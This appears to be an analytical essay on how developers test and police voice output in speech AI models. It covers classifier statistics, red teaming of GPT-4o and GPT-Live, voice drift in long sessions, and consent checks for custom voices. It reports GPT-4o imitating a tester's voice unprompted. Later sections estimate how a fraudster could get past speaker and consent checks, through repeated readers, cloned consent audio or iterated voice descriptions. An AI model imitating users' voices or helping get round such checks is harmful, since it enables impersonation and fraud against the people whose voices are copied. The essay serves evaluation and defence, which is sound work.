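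A preset classifier may have an easier task than these benchmarks suggest, because their speech comes from many speakers in varied conditions, whereas the classifier has clean audio and only a few voices to recognize. It could act immediately on a very low score but wait for a second or third window when the score is borderline. If the model generates speech faster than the product plays it, the classifier could check a sentence before the user hears it. Otherwise, checking speech in advance means delaying it, and three seconds would be too long for a product meant to answer as quickly as a person.

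Full-duplex models raise another difficulty. OpenAI designed GPT-Live to say things like "mhmm" and "yeah" while the user is talking. These sounds often last less than a second, and the next one may not come for a long time.

### The results OpenAI published

OpenAI reported in August 2024 that its classifier caught every deviation from the chosen voice in its test, a recall of 1.0 in both English and other languages. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk of unauthorized voice generation was "minimal".

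The test included speech in other preset voices, clips in which GPT-4o had used a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. The other presets were probably easy to distinguish from the selected one, because OpenAI wants users to be able to tell its presets apart. The human recordings may also have sounded nothing like the selected preset. The clips in which GPT-4o copied a voice are the most informative, because they contain the failure the classifier is meant to stop, but OpenAI gave no separate result for them.

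OpenAI said the system caught all "meaningful" deviations, without defining the word. Some qualification is reasonable, since a model that growls the bear's lines in a bedtime story the user requested is not using an unauthorized voice in any important sense. But the choice of which deviations count can substantially affect the measured recall. Testers who leave out borderline cases will get a higher figure from the same classifier.

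The published table gives performance "over a conversation", so a deviation presumably counts as caught if the classifier detects it at any point. Recall could be 1.0 whether the wrong voice was stopped after half a second or after ten seconds, and OpenAI did not report how long the classifier took.

OpenAI admitted that false alarms outside English caused the system to disconnect more conversations than necessary. It called this a product quality issue and said it was working on it. The non-English figure covers a sample of roughly the 20 most-spoken languages, and OpenAI noted that performance would vary among them.

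An average across languages can hide poor performance in one of them. Suppose a test covers 20 languages equally, half the clips in each are deviations, and the classifier catches every deviation. If precision in 19 of the languages matched English, the classifier could wrongly flag 26% of the acceptable clips in the twentieth and still have an overall precision of 0.95. Speakers of that language would find the product almost unusable.

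OpenAI has not explained the extra disconnections, but research on speaker verification suggests a likely cause. *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages* (Buitrago and Hernando, 2026) compared recordings of the same people speaking two languages. An ideal speaker embedding would stay the same when a person switches language, but in this test the average embedding moved by 0.43 between Spanish and Galician and by 0.79 between Spanish and Portuguese. The maximum possible distance is 2.

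The researchers deliberately used a language-sensitive network and had only 21 speakers for the Galician comparison and 40 for the Portuguese, so another system might do better. Still, the result shows how a classifier could reject the correct voice. If its reference recording is in English and the model is speaking Portuguese, the similarity may fall below a threshold that works well in English.

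Developers can correct for some of this. Hosseini-Kivanani (2026), in *Simple Language Normalization Wins*, measured how embeddings differed when the same people changed language, and removed those directions of variation before comparing voices. Together with a standard adjustment of the scores, this reduced the equal error rate from 2.97% to 2.18% on a test set with 808 speakers. A developer could also store a reference for each preset in every major language, which would be simpler but require more recorded or synthetic speech.

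The 2024 figures may not apply to OpenAI's current product. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live, the system checks the model's output during a conversation and can redirect it, interrupt it or end the call. But the card doesn't specify whether GPT-Live has a voice classifier like GPT-4o's, and it gives no precision or recall for one.

### False alarms when deviations are rare

The classifier's precision was 0.96 in the test, but in real use probably more than 4% of the conversations that ChatGPT cuts off are cut off by mistake. Precision depends on how common deviations are, and they were probably far more common in the test than in real use, because a developer has to collect many wrong voices to find out whether the classifier catches them.

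The effect is easy to calculate. Let *π* be the share of conversations with a deviation, *r* the recall, and *f* the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of ordinary conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. The precision is then

*p* = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

OpenAI did not publish *π*, the share of its test clips that were deviations. Suppose it was half of 1,000 clips. With a recall of 1.0, the classifier would have caught all 500 deviations. For those to make up 96% of its alarms, it must also have flagged about 21 of the 500 acceptable clips, a false-alarm rate of about 4.2%.

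If real deviations occurred in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a million conversations would contain 100, and the classifier would catch them all. It would also wrongly flag 4.2% of the other 999,900, or about 41,700 conversations, so only about 1 alarm in 400 would be correct. To keep its precision at 0.96, the classifier could raise only about 4 false alarms per million conversations.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that half the clips were deviations. The table shows what a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 would imply if that share were different, again with 1 real deviation per 10,000 conversations.

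| Share of test clips that were deviations | Implied false-alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4.2% | 41,700 |
| 10% | 0.46% | 4,600 |
| 1% | 0.042% | 420 |
| 0.01% | 0.00042% | 4 |

The first row is probably too pessimistic about ChatGPT. Disconnecting one in 24 ordinary conversations would annoy many users, and OpenAI acknowledged needless disconnections only outside English. The test may have contained fewer deviations, it may have used unusually difficult clips, or OpenAI may have chosen a more lenient setting for the product, but the published figures don't show which.

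The rate of 1 in 10,000 is also made up, since OpenAI said only that unintended imitation was "rare". But even if 1 conversation in 100 contained a deviation, about four out of five alarms from a classifier with a 4.2% false-alarm rate would be false.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the 50% example, the classifier ends about 417 ordinary conversations for every deviation it catches. A developer should accept that only if it considers one unauthorized voice more than 417 times as harmful as one needless disconnection. That might be reasonable if the model imitates someone's bank manager, but it seems excessive if the model has briefly slipped from one preset into another.

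Standard benchmarks don't settle the question either. The cost measure in *Input Representation, Not Model Size or Pretraining Scale, Shapes Speaker Verification Robustness* is calculated as if the two voices match in 5% of comparisons, but in a product with preset voices, nearly all of the output should match. A threshold chosen to do well on the benchmark would therefore reject the right voice much too often. A developer could publish a clearer measure, the number of false alarms per million ordinary conversations, which doesn't depend on how many deviations it put in the test.

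### What a perfect recall can show

Recall doesn't depend on how common deviations are, so the recall of 1.0 avoids that problem. But it is strong evidence only if OpenAI tested many deviations, and the company gave no sample size.

Suppose the classifier really misses a share *m* of deviations, and testers try *n* independent ones. The probability that it catches them all is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

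(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05.

With 300 trials, *m* is about 1%. A classifier that misses 1 deviation in 100 would therefore still have about a 5% chance of getting a perfect score on the test. With 30 trials the limit is about 10%, and with 3,000 it is about 0.1%. (A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.)

The upper limit on the miss rate is higher for each kind of deviation considered separately. If 300 trials were split equally among other presets, copied voices and human recordings, catching all 100 copied voices would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3% for that group. OpenAI may have had few natural examples to test because GPT-4o rarely copied users' voices by accident.

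Even a 1% miss rate would be low enough for most accidental deviations. If there were 100 per million conversations, the classifier would miss one on average. But someone who wants a cloned voice can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of escaping the classifier, they would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 70 attempts, unless OpenAI noticed the pattern and closed the account.

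The calculation for accidents also assumes that the classifier detects deviations at least as well in practice as in the test. That may be wrong, because the conditions that cause the model to fail can also make its failures harder to detect. For example, a cough or a garbled turn may trigger a one-word reply in the user's voice, which may be too short to classify.

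## Testing the model and the finished product

An output check matters only if the model produces a wrong voice. A tester therefore needs to establish both whether the model can or will speak in another voice and whether that speech reaches a listener through the product.

Testing only the finished product can't show both how often the model produces an unauthorized voice and how often the checks around it miss one. Let *q* be the share of conversations in which the model produces an unauthorized voice, and *m* the share of those that the checks miss. Listeners hear an unauthorized voice in a share *qm* of conversations. Suppose one model produces an unauthorized voice in 1 conversation in 100 and its checks miss 1 in 1,000 of those, while another produces one in 1 conversation in 1,000 and its checks miss 1 in 100. Users of either product would hear an unauthorized voice in 1 conversation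 in 100,000, so they would notice no difference. But if the developers later offered both models through a channel without the checks, listeners would hear an unauthorized voice ten times as often from the first model as from the second.

### Inability, refusal and blocked output

When a user asks for a politician's voice and doesn't get it, the model may be unable to produce the voice, it may have learned to decline such requests, or it may have produced the voice before a separate program cut off the audio. A tester should find out which of these happened, even if the user doesn't care.

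Making a model unable to imitate other voices protects against both deliberate requests and accidental imitation. *F-Actor* (2026) aims for this by limiting its full-duplex research model to a small fixed pool of speaker embeddings. The paper says this prevents the model from imitating arbitrary or identifiable real people. Further training may remove such a limit, however. Moshi had only one voice until NVIDIA trained it to accept voice prompts.

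A model that refuses every request for an impression could still imitate people by accident, such as when a user coughs and then hears a reply in their own voice. An output check that blocks imitations can stop accidental ones too, but it works only in products that include it.

To tell these cases apart, testers need access to the model with the checks switched off, and they need to listen to its output because a transcript can mislead them. The transcript looks like a failure if the model announces an impression of a film star but stays in its preset voice, and it looks fine if the model gives an ordinary answer about the weather in the user's own voice.

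### Conditions that a test should cover

Requests for impressions are the obvious first test. Many are harmless, such as those for a pirate or a sleepy grandfather, so testers need a rule for when a character voice becomes an imitation of a real person. They also need to test what happens when the input includes speech from someone other than the user, such as a passenger in the car or a voice on the radio.

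Noisy audio is worth testing separately. OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that poor audio, background noise, echoes and interruptions, whether intentional or not, weakened GPT-4o's safety behavior in general. The company had also linked some unrequested imitations to coughs and noisy surroundings.

OpenAI made much of its test audio by having Voice Engine read existing written tests aloud. This is an easy way to get thousands of spoken prompts, but OpenAI acknowledged that such tests may not capture background noise, cross-talk or unusual intonation. A test set made entirely this way would leave out the conditions in which GPT-4o was most likely to copy someone's voice.

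Tests of both the model and the checks around it also need to cover several languages. Recordings by OpenAI's multilingual testers showed that its speaker-match classifier performed unevenly across languages, and OpenAI reused some of the recordings for targeted tests.

Each deployment channel needs separate tests, because a setting that works in one channel may do nothing in another. *Field report* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, describes how a team that translates Spanish church services into English tried a preview of a Gemini translation model. The team selected "Kore", a female preset voice, and played the model a sermon by a man. The service accepted the setting but returned a full translation in a male voice that seemed to follow the preacher's. The team got the same result in June and July 2026. The translated voice also audibly changed character during one unbroken session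 of about ten minutes.

This report comes from one team, which judged the voice by ear, and a translation model may well carry over the speaker's voice on purpose. The team liked hearing the speaker's voice carried over and mainly wanted the voice to stay the same. Even so, a tester who checked only whether the service accepted the preset's name would have recorded a pass.

### GPT-4o's testers and the "No!" clip

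OpenAI recruited more than 100 external red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, to test GPT-4o. Together they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. They worked from early March to late June 2024, in four phases that OpenAI describes in the system card.

In the first phase, 10 people tested early versions of the model in single-turn exchanges. In the second, 30 people tested versions with early safeguards, in both single-turn exchanges and longer conversations. In the third, 65 people tested release candidates. All three phases used an internal tool. In the fourth phase, 65 testers talked with the model in real time through Advanced Voice Mode in the iOS app, as customers would.

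Only the last phase therefore tested the finished product, and only on iPhones and other Apple devices. External testing of the API was still under way when OpenAI published the card on August 8. The card's conclusions about voice mostly concern ChatGPT and give less assurance about the API, where outside companies write the instructions and build their own apps around the model.

Impersonation was one of the subjects for testers to explore, but the best-known result involved no attempt at it. In a recording published by OpenAI, the model is talking with a tester when it suddenly shouts "No!" and continues the sentence in a voice similar to the tester's. Futurism called it "an almost uncanny rendition of the user's voice" and could find no reason for the outburst.

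OpenAI didn't explain this clip. The model predicts how audio will continue, and it probably switched briefly from generating its own side of the conversation to generating the tester's. This could happen without any attempt to imitate someone, and training the model to refuse requests wouldn't have helped.

The one clear imitation in the clip shows that the model can imitate a voice, but not how often it does. OpenAI called such instances rare without giving a count, and didn't say which phase the recording came from or whether the output classifier was running. Its conclusion did distinguish the model from the finished product, conceding that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model" but arguing that the classifier would end any conversation in which it occurred.

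Red teaming is a poor way to measure how often a rare failure happens. Suppose unrequested imitation happens in 1 conversation in 10,000, and each of the 65 testers in the final phase holds 50 conversations, for a total of 3,250. (The rate and the number of conversations per tester are made up.) The chance that none of them hears an imitation is (1 − 1/10,000)³²⁵⁰, or about 72%. The same rate would produce about 100 imitations in a million conversations with customers. Skilled testers improve the odds of hearing one by seeking out difficult conditions, but the failure rate they find doesn't represent ordinary use. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, a developer has to run a very large number of ordinary conversations and check the audio automatically.

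### GPT-Live's testers

According to the GPT-Live card that OpenAI published on July 8, 2026, internal and external testers tried the model in multiple languages with no system-level mitigations. The first round, before any safety training, gave OpenAI a baseline, and two more followed as the safeguards improved. Subjects included impersonation, childlike voices, scams and distorted audio.

This design is better for studying the model, since no classifier could hide the model's failures. GPT-4o's fourth phase was more useful for learning about the product, and the GPT-Live card doesn't describe a similar round in the finished app.

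The early tests led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It judged other areas, such as voice cloning and impersonation, "policy-compliant by default". That is encouraging because it suggests the model didn't readily copy people even before OpenAI had trained it to behave safely. But it only describes the model's behavior in the tests, and that good behavior could have several causes.

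The model may have been unable to clone a voice, or its ordinary training may already have taught it to speak in the preset voices, even without safety training. The testers may also have missed the conditions under which it fails, especially if failures were as rare as GPT-4o's. The result also depends on the policy, which might allow a rough impression of an accent or a cartoon villain.

That September, the API began offering voices made from a recording, which suggests that the model already had this ability when it was tested. OpenAI might have added it in the two months after the card, but more likely the testers had no way to supply a suitable voice sample.

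A stricter test would try to bring out the model's ability to copy a speaker's voice. OpenAI took this approach when it measured how much GPT-4o could help someone create a biological threat. It trained a research-only version that answered such questions without refusing, so that the result reflected what the model knew. For voices, a developer could train a version of the model to follow any voice prompt. If that version still couldn't copy a speaker after a serious effort, the developer would have good evidence that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI describes no such test in either card.

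The GPT-Live card also gives no figures on whether the output matched the selected voice. Its two tables of safety scores cover eight kinds of content, including self-harm, hate and personal data, but none of the eight concerns whose voice the model used. GPT-4o's card at least gave precision and recall for its classifier.

The card also does not cover the version that people now use. The July tests were on GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, but a current OpenAI help page lists GPT-Live-1.1 and GPT-Live-1.1 Quip as the models behind ChatGPT's Live option. Because the model's training is one of the protections, a developer should repeat the voice tests after changing the model, even though a small update may leave the voice behavior unchanged.

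### Measuring the voice over time

Researchers outside the large companies have published more about voice consistency, mostly on models that anyone can download. They test whether a model starts to sound like the user and whether its voice drifts until it sounds like nobody in particular.

In 2024, Kyutai tested for the first fault by comparing Moshi's speech with the two speakers' voices. To check for drift, the researchers then grouped the speech segments by start time. In each five-second group from 20 to 45 seconds into the conversation, between 98.4% and 99.3% of segments were closer to Moshi's voice than to the other speaker's, with no downward trend.

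Those groups contain 10,051 of the test's 10,382 segments. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about speech after the first minute, although *Moshi* presents the model as able to hold five-minute conversations.

In a longer test from October 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues (*Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, 2026) ran ten-minute conversations with Moshi, PersonaPlex and two other publicly available full-duplex models, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Raon-SpeechChat. Each model had 90 conversations in English, three for each combination of ten everyday topics and three simulated personalities. The simulated user was a language model connected to speech recognition and a synthetic voice, so its replies depended on what the tested model had just said. It always waited for the tested model to finish speaking.

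The researchers cut each model's speech into pieces of two to three seconds and computed a speaker embedding for each. They averaged the embeddings from the first minute and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a reference *v* for that conversation. If a later minute contained *n* pieces with embeddings *z*₁ to *z*ₙ, also of length 1, its score was

(*z*₁·*v* + *z*₂·*v* + … + *z*ₙ·*v*) / *n*.

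The table shows the average cosine similarity between the model's voice in each minute and its voice at the start.

| Model | 2nd minute | 5th minute | 8th minute | 10th minute | Conversations scored in 10th minute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.775 | 0.762 | 0.764 | 0.734 | 27 |
| Moshi | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.590 | none | 0 |
| PersonaPlex | 0.733 | 0.636 | 0.327 | 0.284 | 49 |
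| Raon-SpeechChat | 0.816 | 0.804 | 0.688 | 0.234 | 12 |

MiniCPM-o's voice hardly changed, while PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat ended up sounding very different from how they had sounded earlier. A test that stopped after two minutes would have ranked Raon-SpeechChat first.

The late scores in the last column cover only the conversations that were still running, which may not be typical. The simulation ended a conversation when the model failed to respond three times in a row, and 97% of Moshi's conversations had ended this way by the tenth minute. The researchers also scored a minute only if it contained at least five seconds of usable speech.

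A low score can also mean that the speech has broken down so far that it hardly makes sense to ask whose voice it is, rather than that the model has taken on somebody else's voice. This happened to PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat in the final minute, when a speech recognizer's transcripts had word error rates of about 98% and 99% against the models' intended text. One of Raon-SpeechChat's late replies came out as "Shyash sh".

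PersonaPlex's voice changed well before that. In the seventh minute, its similarity had already fallen to 0.437, while its word error rate was still 17.6%. A listener could have followed most of the words and noticed that the voice was starting to sound like someone else's.

One possible cause is how PersonaPlex stores the conversation. It keeps about four minutes of context and discards anything older, and its voice prompt comes at the beginning. If the prompt is discarded too, the model can base its voice only on its own recent speech, so small errors could build up. The similarity does fall faster from the fifth minute onward. Moshi, which has the same underlying architecture but learned its voice in training, lost much less similarity by the eighth minute. This explanation is a guess based on the timing, and other differences between the two models might account for the result.

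NVIDIA's researchers found a similar pattern in a newer system. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) presents a full-duplex model in which a separate component generates speech from text and a three-second voice prompt. In *VoiceChat-TTS* (2026), the researchers tested that component by grouping recordings by the same speaker into artificial conversations of several turns and comparing each generated turn with the voice prompt.

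The average similarity fell from 0.757 in the first turn to 0.685 in the fourth for speakers who weren't in the training data, but only from 0.785 to 0.778 for speakers who were. The word error rate and predicted sound quality for the unfamiliar speakers barely changed, so a developer who tracked only those two measures would have missed the drift.

A developer who offers only a few voices can train the model on all of them, which seems to make the voices more stable as well as easier to police. But the test covered only four turns, and it could not measure accidental imitation of the user's voice because the component receives no audio from the user.

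A voice can drift even when there is only one speaker. *MOSS-TTS Technical Report* (2026) tested a text-to-speech model on readings of up to about an hour, measuring voice similarity in three-second windows across 240 recordings. The model still worked at that length, and its main weakness was that the voice gradually drifted. The voice drifted less when the model generated speech as a continuation of existing audio, and similarity then stayed fairly steady for more than 30 minutes.

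### Reading a similarity score

These figures are not percentages of identity. In NVIDIA's test, real recordings of the same speaker averaged 0.830, while one cloning system, Chatterbox, scored 0.887. A clone can score higher than real recordings, perhaps because it reproduces the sample's tone and recording conditions along with the voice. The 0.9 threshold in *SpeechDialogueFactory*, which is a default for a different network, would reject a genuine recording with the average score in NVIDIA's test.

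Real voices also appear to drift. *A Comprehensive Objective Evaluation of Modern Text-to-Speech for Turkish* (2026) cut long recordings into two-second pieces and measured each piece's similarity to the reference. Similarity fell over time for every synthetic system tested and for genuine human recordings, so part of the decline came from the measurement. Kim and colleagues published no human baseline, but MiniCPM-o can partly stand in for one because it declined only slightly under the same method. PersonaPlex's drop is far too large for measurement alone to explain, but MiniCPM-o's drop of 0.04 might not be real drift.

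Kim and colleagues compared each model's output with its own first minute, which suits a study of change. But in a product with presets, the model could start in the wrong voice, stay in it for ten minutes and still get an excellent score. Testers of such a product should compare the output with an approved recording of the preset and, separately, with the user's voice. If similarity to the preset falls while similarity to the user's voice stays flat, the voice is drifting. If similarity to the user's voice rises, the model is copying it.

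Even then, an embedding only approximates a listener's judgment. *VIPBench* (2026) provides human judgments of whether voices belong to the same person, which developers can use to check their automatic scores. Its 100 speakers are all public figures speaking American English, and nearly all of its clones come from one commercial system. A conversational model is most likely to accidentally copy the voice of its own user, who usually isn't famous and may not be speaking English. Developers would have to collect their own listener judgments for that case.

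### Whether drift can be reduced

Drift in long sessions can be at least partly fixed. Kim and colleagues retrained three of their models to behave in long conversations as they did in short ones. They also had the models keep the opening prompt and roughly the last ten seconds in full, and compress each earlier second into a single token.

The two changes together raised PersonaPlex's similarity over the last two minutes of a ten-minute session from 0.337 to 0.617, and it was still 0.579 near the end of a twenty-minute session. With the retraining alone, it had fallen to 0.158 by that point. The retraining used conversations of about ten minutes, so a ten-minute test would not have shown how far similarity fell afterward.

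The compression discards some of what the user said. Before compression, MiniCPM-o could repeat a fact from the start of a session about 86% of the time, even after ten minutes, but it did much worse with the compressed history. A developer might reasonably prefer to limit session length, or to restart the model occasionally with a fresh voice sample and a summary of the conversation. Kim and colleagues used short segments and such summaries to produce stable speech for their training data.

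These results come from open research models, and commercial products may be much steadier. The researchers used GPT-Live-1 only to play the user in one experiment, where it interrupted and murmured along as a person might. The main findings largely held. The researchers didn't report how steady GPT-Live-1's own voice was.

### The minimum evidence to ask for

A developer that says its product speaks only in preset voices should first state which model version and deployment channel it tested, and when. A result for an iPhone app in June doesn't cover an API in September, and a new version needs new tests.

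The developer should then report two sets of results, one for the model with the surrounding checks switched off and one for the finished product. Each set should give the number of conversations and failures separately for requested impressions, other people's speech in the input, noisy audio, long sessions and each major language. Even zero failures are informative if readers know the number of attempts. A developer that claims the model can't clone voices should also describe how hard it tried to make the model do so.

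The developer should compute the scores from the audio and report which recording served as the reference, what score genuine speech gets on the same scale, and how well the threshold agrees with human listeners. For long sessions, the developer should also show the score minute by minute and state how many conversations were still running at each point.

For the finished product, the developer should also report how many seconds of the wrong voice a listener hears before the system cuts it off, and how often the system mistakenly interrupts an ordinary conversation. The developer can publish all of this without revealing how anyone caused a failure.

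## Adding custom voices without opening general cloning

OpenAI kept GPT-Live to preset voices for about two months. When ChatGPT switched to the model in July 2026, it offered nine voices that OpenAI had remastered for the switch. In September, OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers with more preset voices and invited businesses that wanted their own voice to contact its sales team. By October, any API customer could create a voice from a written description, and approved customers could create one from a recording.

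OpenAI already offered custom voices through its API. In December 2025, the company announced in *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) that its latest speech models followed a customer's sample more faithfully than earlier ones. It still limited custom voices to "eligible customers", citing safety.

### GPT-Live in ChatGPT and in the API

OpenAI's July announcement said GPT-Live used "a set of predefined voices in ChatGPT". That is still true in ChatGPT, but it no longer holds everywhere the model is used.

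The two channels also differ in who hears the voice. ChatGPT users usually hear a voice they picked themselves, while a business using the API picks the voice its callers hear. OpenAI sells GPT-Live-1 for phone calls such as restaurant reservations and customer support. An imitation could do much more harm on these calls because the listener may be a stranger who doesn't know which voices the business could choose from.

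OpenAI put the looser rules in the riskier channel, but businesses have some of the best reasons to want a custom voice, and OpenAI can vet them one at a time. It couldn't do that for the more than 150 million people a week who talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation.

Custom voices also change what an output check can establish. A voice classifier in ChatGPT would need only nine references, one for each preset, but for a custom voice the reference would have to come from the customer's sample. A match would show that the model had kept to that voice, but not that the customer had any right to it. Readers assessing the API therefore need evidence about whom OpenAI approves and how well it checks consent, in addition to the July red teaming of GPT-Live.

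ChatGPT and the API do share one safeguard. Since July 31, supported GPT-Live audio from both has carried SynthID, a watermark that software can detect, and OpenAI offers a public tool for checking audio files. This helps someone who has a recording and a reason to be suspicious, but it doesn't help much during a phone call.

### Creating a voice from a recording

A customer that wants to copy a voice first needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI's guide to custom voices doesn't list the criteria for approval. It tells interested companies to contact the sales team, and attempts to use the feature from an account without access return an error.

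The speaker then makes two recordings. In the first, the consent recording, the speaker reads a set sentence in one of 16 languages. In the English version, the speaker claims to own the voice and consents to OpenAI using it "to create a synthetic voice model". The recording must contain only that sentence, and any departure from the script causes a failure.

The second recording is the sample the model copies. For GPT-Live, OpenAI recommends 10 to 60 seconds containing several complete sentences, and the service requires at least five seconds of actual speech. It rejects the request if the two recordings come from different speakers. If everything passes, the customer gets an ID for the voice and enters it in the settings when a conversation starts. Changing the voice requires a new session.

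Using two recordings makes sense because a voice copied from the consent sentence might sound like someone reading a legal notice, and a separate sample lets the actor perform. But it also makes fraud possible, since a customer could read the consent sentence and attach a recording of someone else, which the speaker check is meant to prevent.

Each organization can create at most 20 voices from recordings. That is enough for a company with a few spokespeople but too few for a public cloning website with thousands of users, so the cap limits what an approved customer could do by reselling its access. It also rules out some good uses, such as a charity restoring the voices of hundreds of patients, unless OpenAI makes an exception. Because the cap applies to each organization separately, 1,000 approved customers could still create 20,000 voices.

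OpenAI stores the voice and gives the customer only an ID, so the voice can be withdrawn later. According to the guide, a revoked voice stops working, but there is no explanation of who can revoke one or how a speaker would ask. Customers also can't create a voice under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI's arrangement for customers that don't want it to keep their data, so an investigator should have more data to examine if a speaker complains.

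### What a consent phrase proves

The set phrase is good at stopping the simplest fraud, which is taking a voice sample from an existing recording. A podcast or voicemail greeting is very unlikely to include the speaker consenting to a synthetic voice model. Speakers who read the phrase also learn roughly what they are agreeing to, so it's harder to trick an actor into taking part without knowing that the result will be a copy of their voice.

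The speaker consents to OpenAI's use of the voice, but the consent phrase doesn't specify the customer, the purpose, the length of the agreement or the payment. An actor who thinks she is voicing a museum guide would read the same words as one who is voicing a debt collector. The contract between actor and customer has to settle these terms, and the recording doesn't show that such a contract exists. The phrase alone would also not satisfy the NO FAKES Act, which would require a written license.

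A customer may also be able to reuse a recording of a fixed consent phrase long after the actor read it. OpenAI lets customers use one consent recording for several attempts at copying the same actor's voice, which helps when the first copy sounds wrong. The consent ID doesn't work in another project, but the guide describes nothing that would stop a customer from uploading the same audio file there months later for a job the actor never heard about.

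Speechify, a company that sells synthetic speech, tries to close this gap. According to its *Voice cloning consent*, the service issues a phrase, the speaker reads it aloud, and software compares the recording with both the phrase and the voice the customer wants to clone. If the phrase is new each time, an old recording won't match it. Speechify previously accepted a name and an email address as consent, but it switched that option off on September 23, 2026, without its usual 12 months' notice, and called the method "a safety liability".

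Neither method stops a fraudster who already has another cloning tool. That person can generate the consent sentence in the victim's voice and submit the result, and a freshly issued phrase delays them only by the few seconds it takes to type.

The speaker check probably wouldn't catch this, because cloning systems are good at what the check measures. In the NVIDIA test described earlier, one cloning system scored higher than real recordings of the same speaker. If OpenAI's network behaved similarly, raising the threshold would turn away many genuine speakers before it stopped the clone. A developer would need a separate test for synthetic speech, and OpenAI's guide doesn't mention one.

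Honest customers can also have reason to submit a synthetic consent recording. In October 2026, a developer asked on Google's forum whether a licensed synthetic voice could serve as the reference for Google's voice replication feature. No person has that voice, so software would have to read the consent statement. A check that accepts this recording would have trouble rejecting one made with a clone of a real person's voice.

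A fraudster who has already cloned a voice has much of what OpenAI's feature would provide, which limits the extra harm. But a tool that reads typed text aloud is less useful to a scammer than a model that can hold a phone conversation in the same voice. Customer approval is the main protection because it can stop the fraudster before the software processes any audio.

### How often the speaker check could fail

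OpenAI's guide gives no error rates for the speaker check, and neither do Google's instructions for its similar features, but research on speaker verification allows a rough estimate. The 21-word English consent sentence takes about seven to ten seconds to read. In the earlier comparison of recordings cut to different lengths, the equal error rate was 1.2% at ten seconds.

If OpenAI's check wrongly accepted 1.2% of mismatched speakers, a fraudster with a stolen sample could ask different people to read the consent sentence until one of them passed. The chance of at least one success with *n* independent readers is

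1 − (1 − 0.012)ⁿ,

which reaches one half at 58 readers. Someone who chose readers with voices like the victim's would need fewer. On the other hand, 57 rejected recordings from one approved customer should be easy for OpenAI to notice.

OpenAI can also use a stricter threshold here than in a live conversation, because after a false alarm an actor only has to record for another minute. Suppose a stricter setting wrongly accepts 0.1% of mismatched speakers and rejects 10% of genuine ones. The fraudster would then need about 700 readers for an even chance of getting one accepted, while 99% of genuine speakers would pass within two attempts if the errors were independent.

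Repeated attempts might not be independent for everyone. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-Live's custom voices support English accents, but the guide provides the consent sentence in 16 languages and doesn't require both recordings to be in the same one. A Portuguese actor might read the consent in Portuguese and the sample in English. Buitrago and Hernando found that speaker embeddings can change a lot when a person switches languages, so this actor might fail repeatedly because of the language difference, which a second attempt wouldn't fix. Customers could avoid much of the risk by recording both in English.

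### Creating a voice from a description

OpenAI calls its other method prompt-to-voice. The customer describes a voice, such as that of a calm adult with a mid-range pitch and an American accent, and the service creates it. The guide suggests nine qualities to describe, including age, texture, speaking rate and how distinctive the voice should be. The method requires no sample, consent recording or special approval. An organization can save up to 100 of these voices, which work only with GPT-Live.

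Customers can add an example script of up to 2,000 characters to guide the result, and the service writes one if they don't. This suggests that the service first generates a sample of the new voice reading the script and then uses that sample as the voice prompt, although OpenAI doesn't confirm it. If so, the model receives described and recorded voices in much the same form. In the earlier notation, the customer still influences the sample *s* but can't upload it.

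This removes the easiest way to copy a particular person, because words are a poor way to identify a voice. If each of the nine qualities had three distinguishable levels, there would be 3⁹, or 19,683, combinations, with about 400,000 of the world's eight billion people for each if they were spread evenly. The three levels are made up, and accents alone have many more. A described voice will therefore almost certainly resemble somebody's, but it is unlikely to match a person the customer has in mind. OpenAI warns that the voices might not be unique even among its own customers.

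A determined customer can improve the odds of getting a likeness by trying repeatedly. Suppose 1 in 1,000 voices generated from a careful description would pass for a certain actor. A customer who created all 100 permitted voices would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one good likeness. If the rate were 1 in 100, the chance would be about 63%. The customer could also compute a speaker embedding for each voice and adjust the description toward the target, which would be more efficient than independent tries.

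The search would be cheap. Creating a voice is free, but the service returns no preview, so the customer has to listen to it in a GPT-Live session. At OpenAI's price of $0.05 a minute for the voice layer, listening to all 100 voices for a minute each would cost about $5. The cap on voices limits the search more than the price does, although the guide doesn't explain whether deleting a voice makes room for another.

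Delivery can add to a likeness, as it probably did with Sky. OpenAI advises customers to repeat the description in each conversation's instructions, which can also control tone, pace and style. A voice that is only fairly close to an actor's may become convincing once it has the actor's pauses and favorite expressions.

### Rules that software applies and rules that customers must follow

OpenAI's software enforces most of the important rules for recorded voices. It rejects accounts without access, consent recordings that depart from the script, samples from a different speaker and samples with too little speech. These checks don't rely on customers acting in good faith, although a clever customer may get around some of them.

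Most of the rules for described voices are instructions to customers. Customers must not request the voice of a named person, a public figure or a fictional character, and they must describe only adult voices. They must also tell listeners the speech is AI-generated and leave any watermark in place. The guide doesn't mention software that blocks forbidden requests. OpenAI may well have some, but the customer agreement is the only protection an outsider can confirm from the guide.

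Some of these rules would be easier to automate than others. A filter could catch an actor's name in a description, but it would miss a precise account of how the same actor talks. Software could estimate the age of a finished voice and reject those that sound like a child's. It would sometimes reject high, light adult voices, which is tolerable when the voice is invented and the customer can ask for another. To automate disclosure, OpenAI would have to insert the announcement itself, because a filter can't make a restaurant tell its callers that they are talking to a machine.

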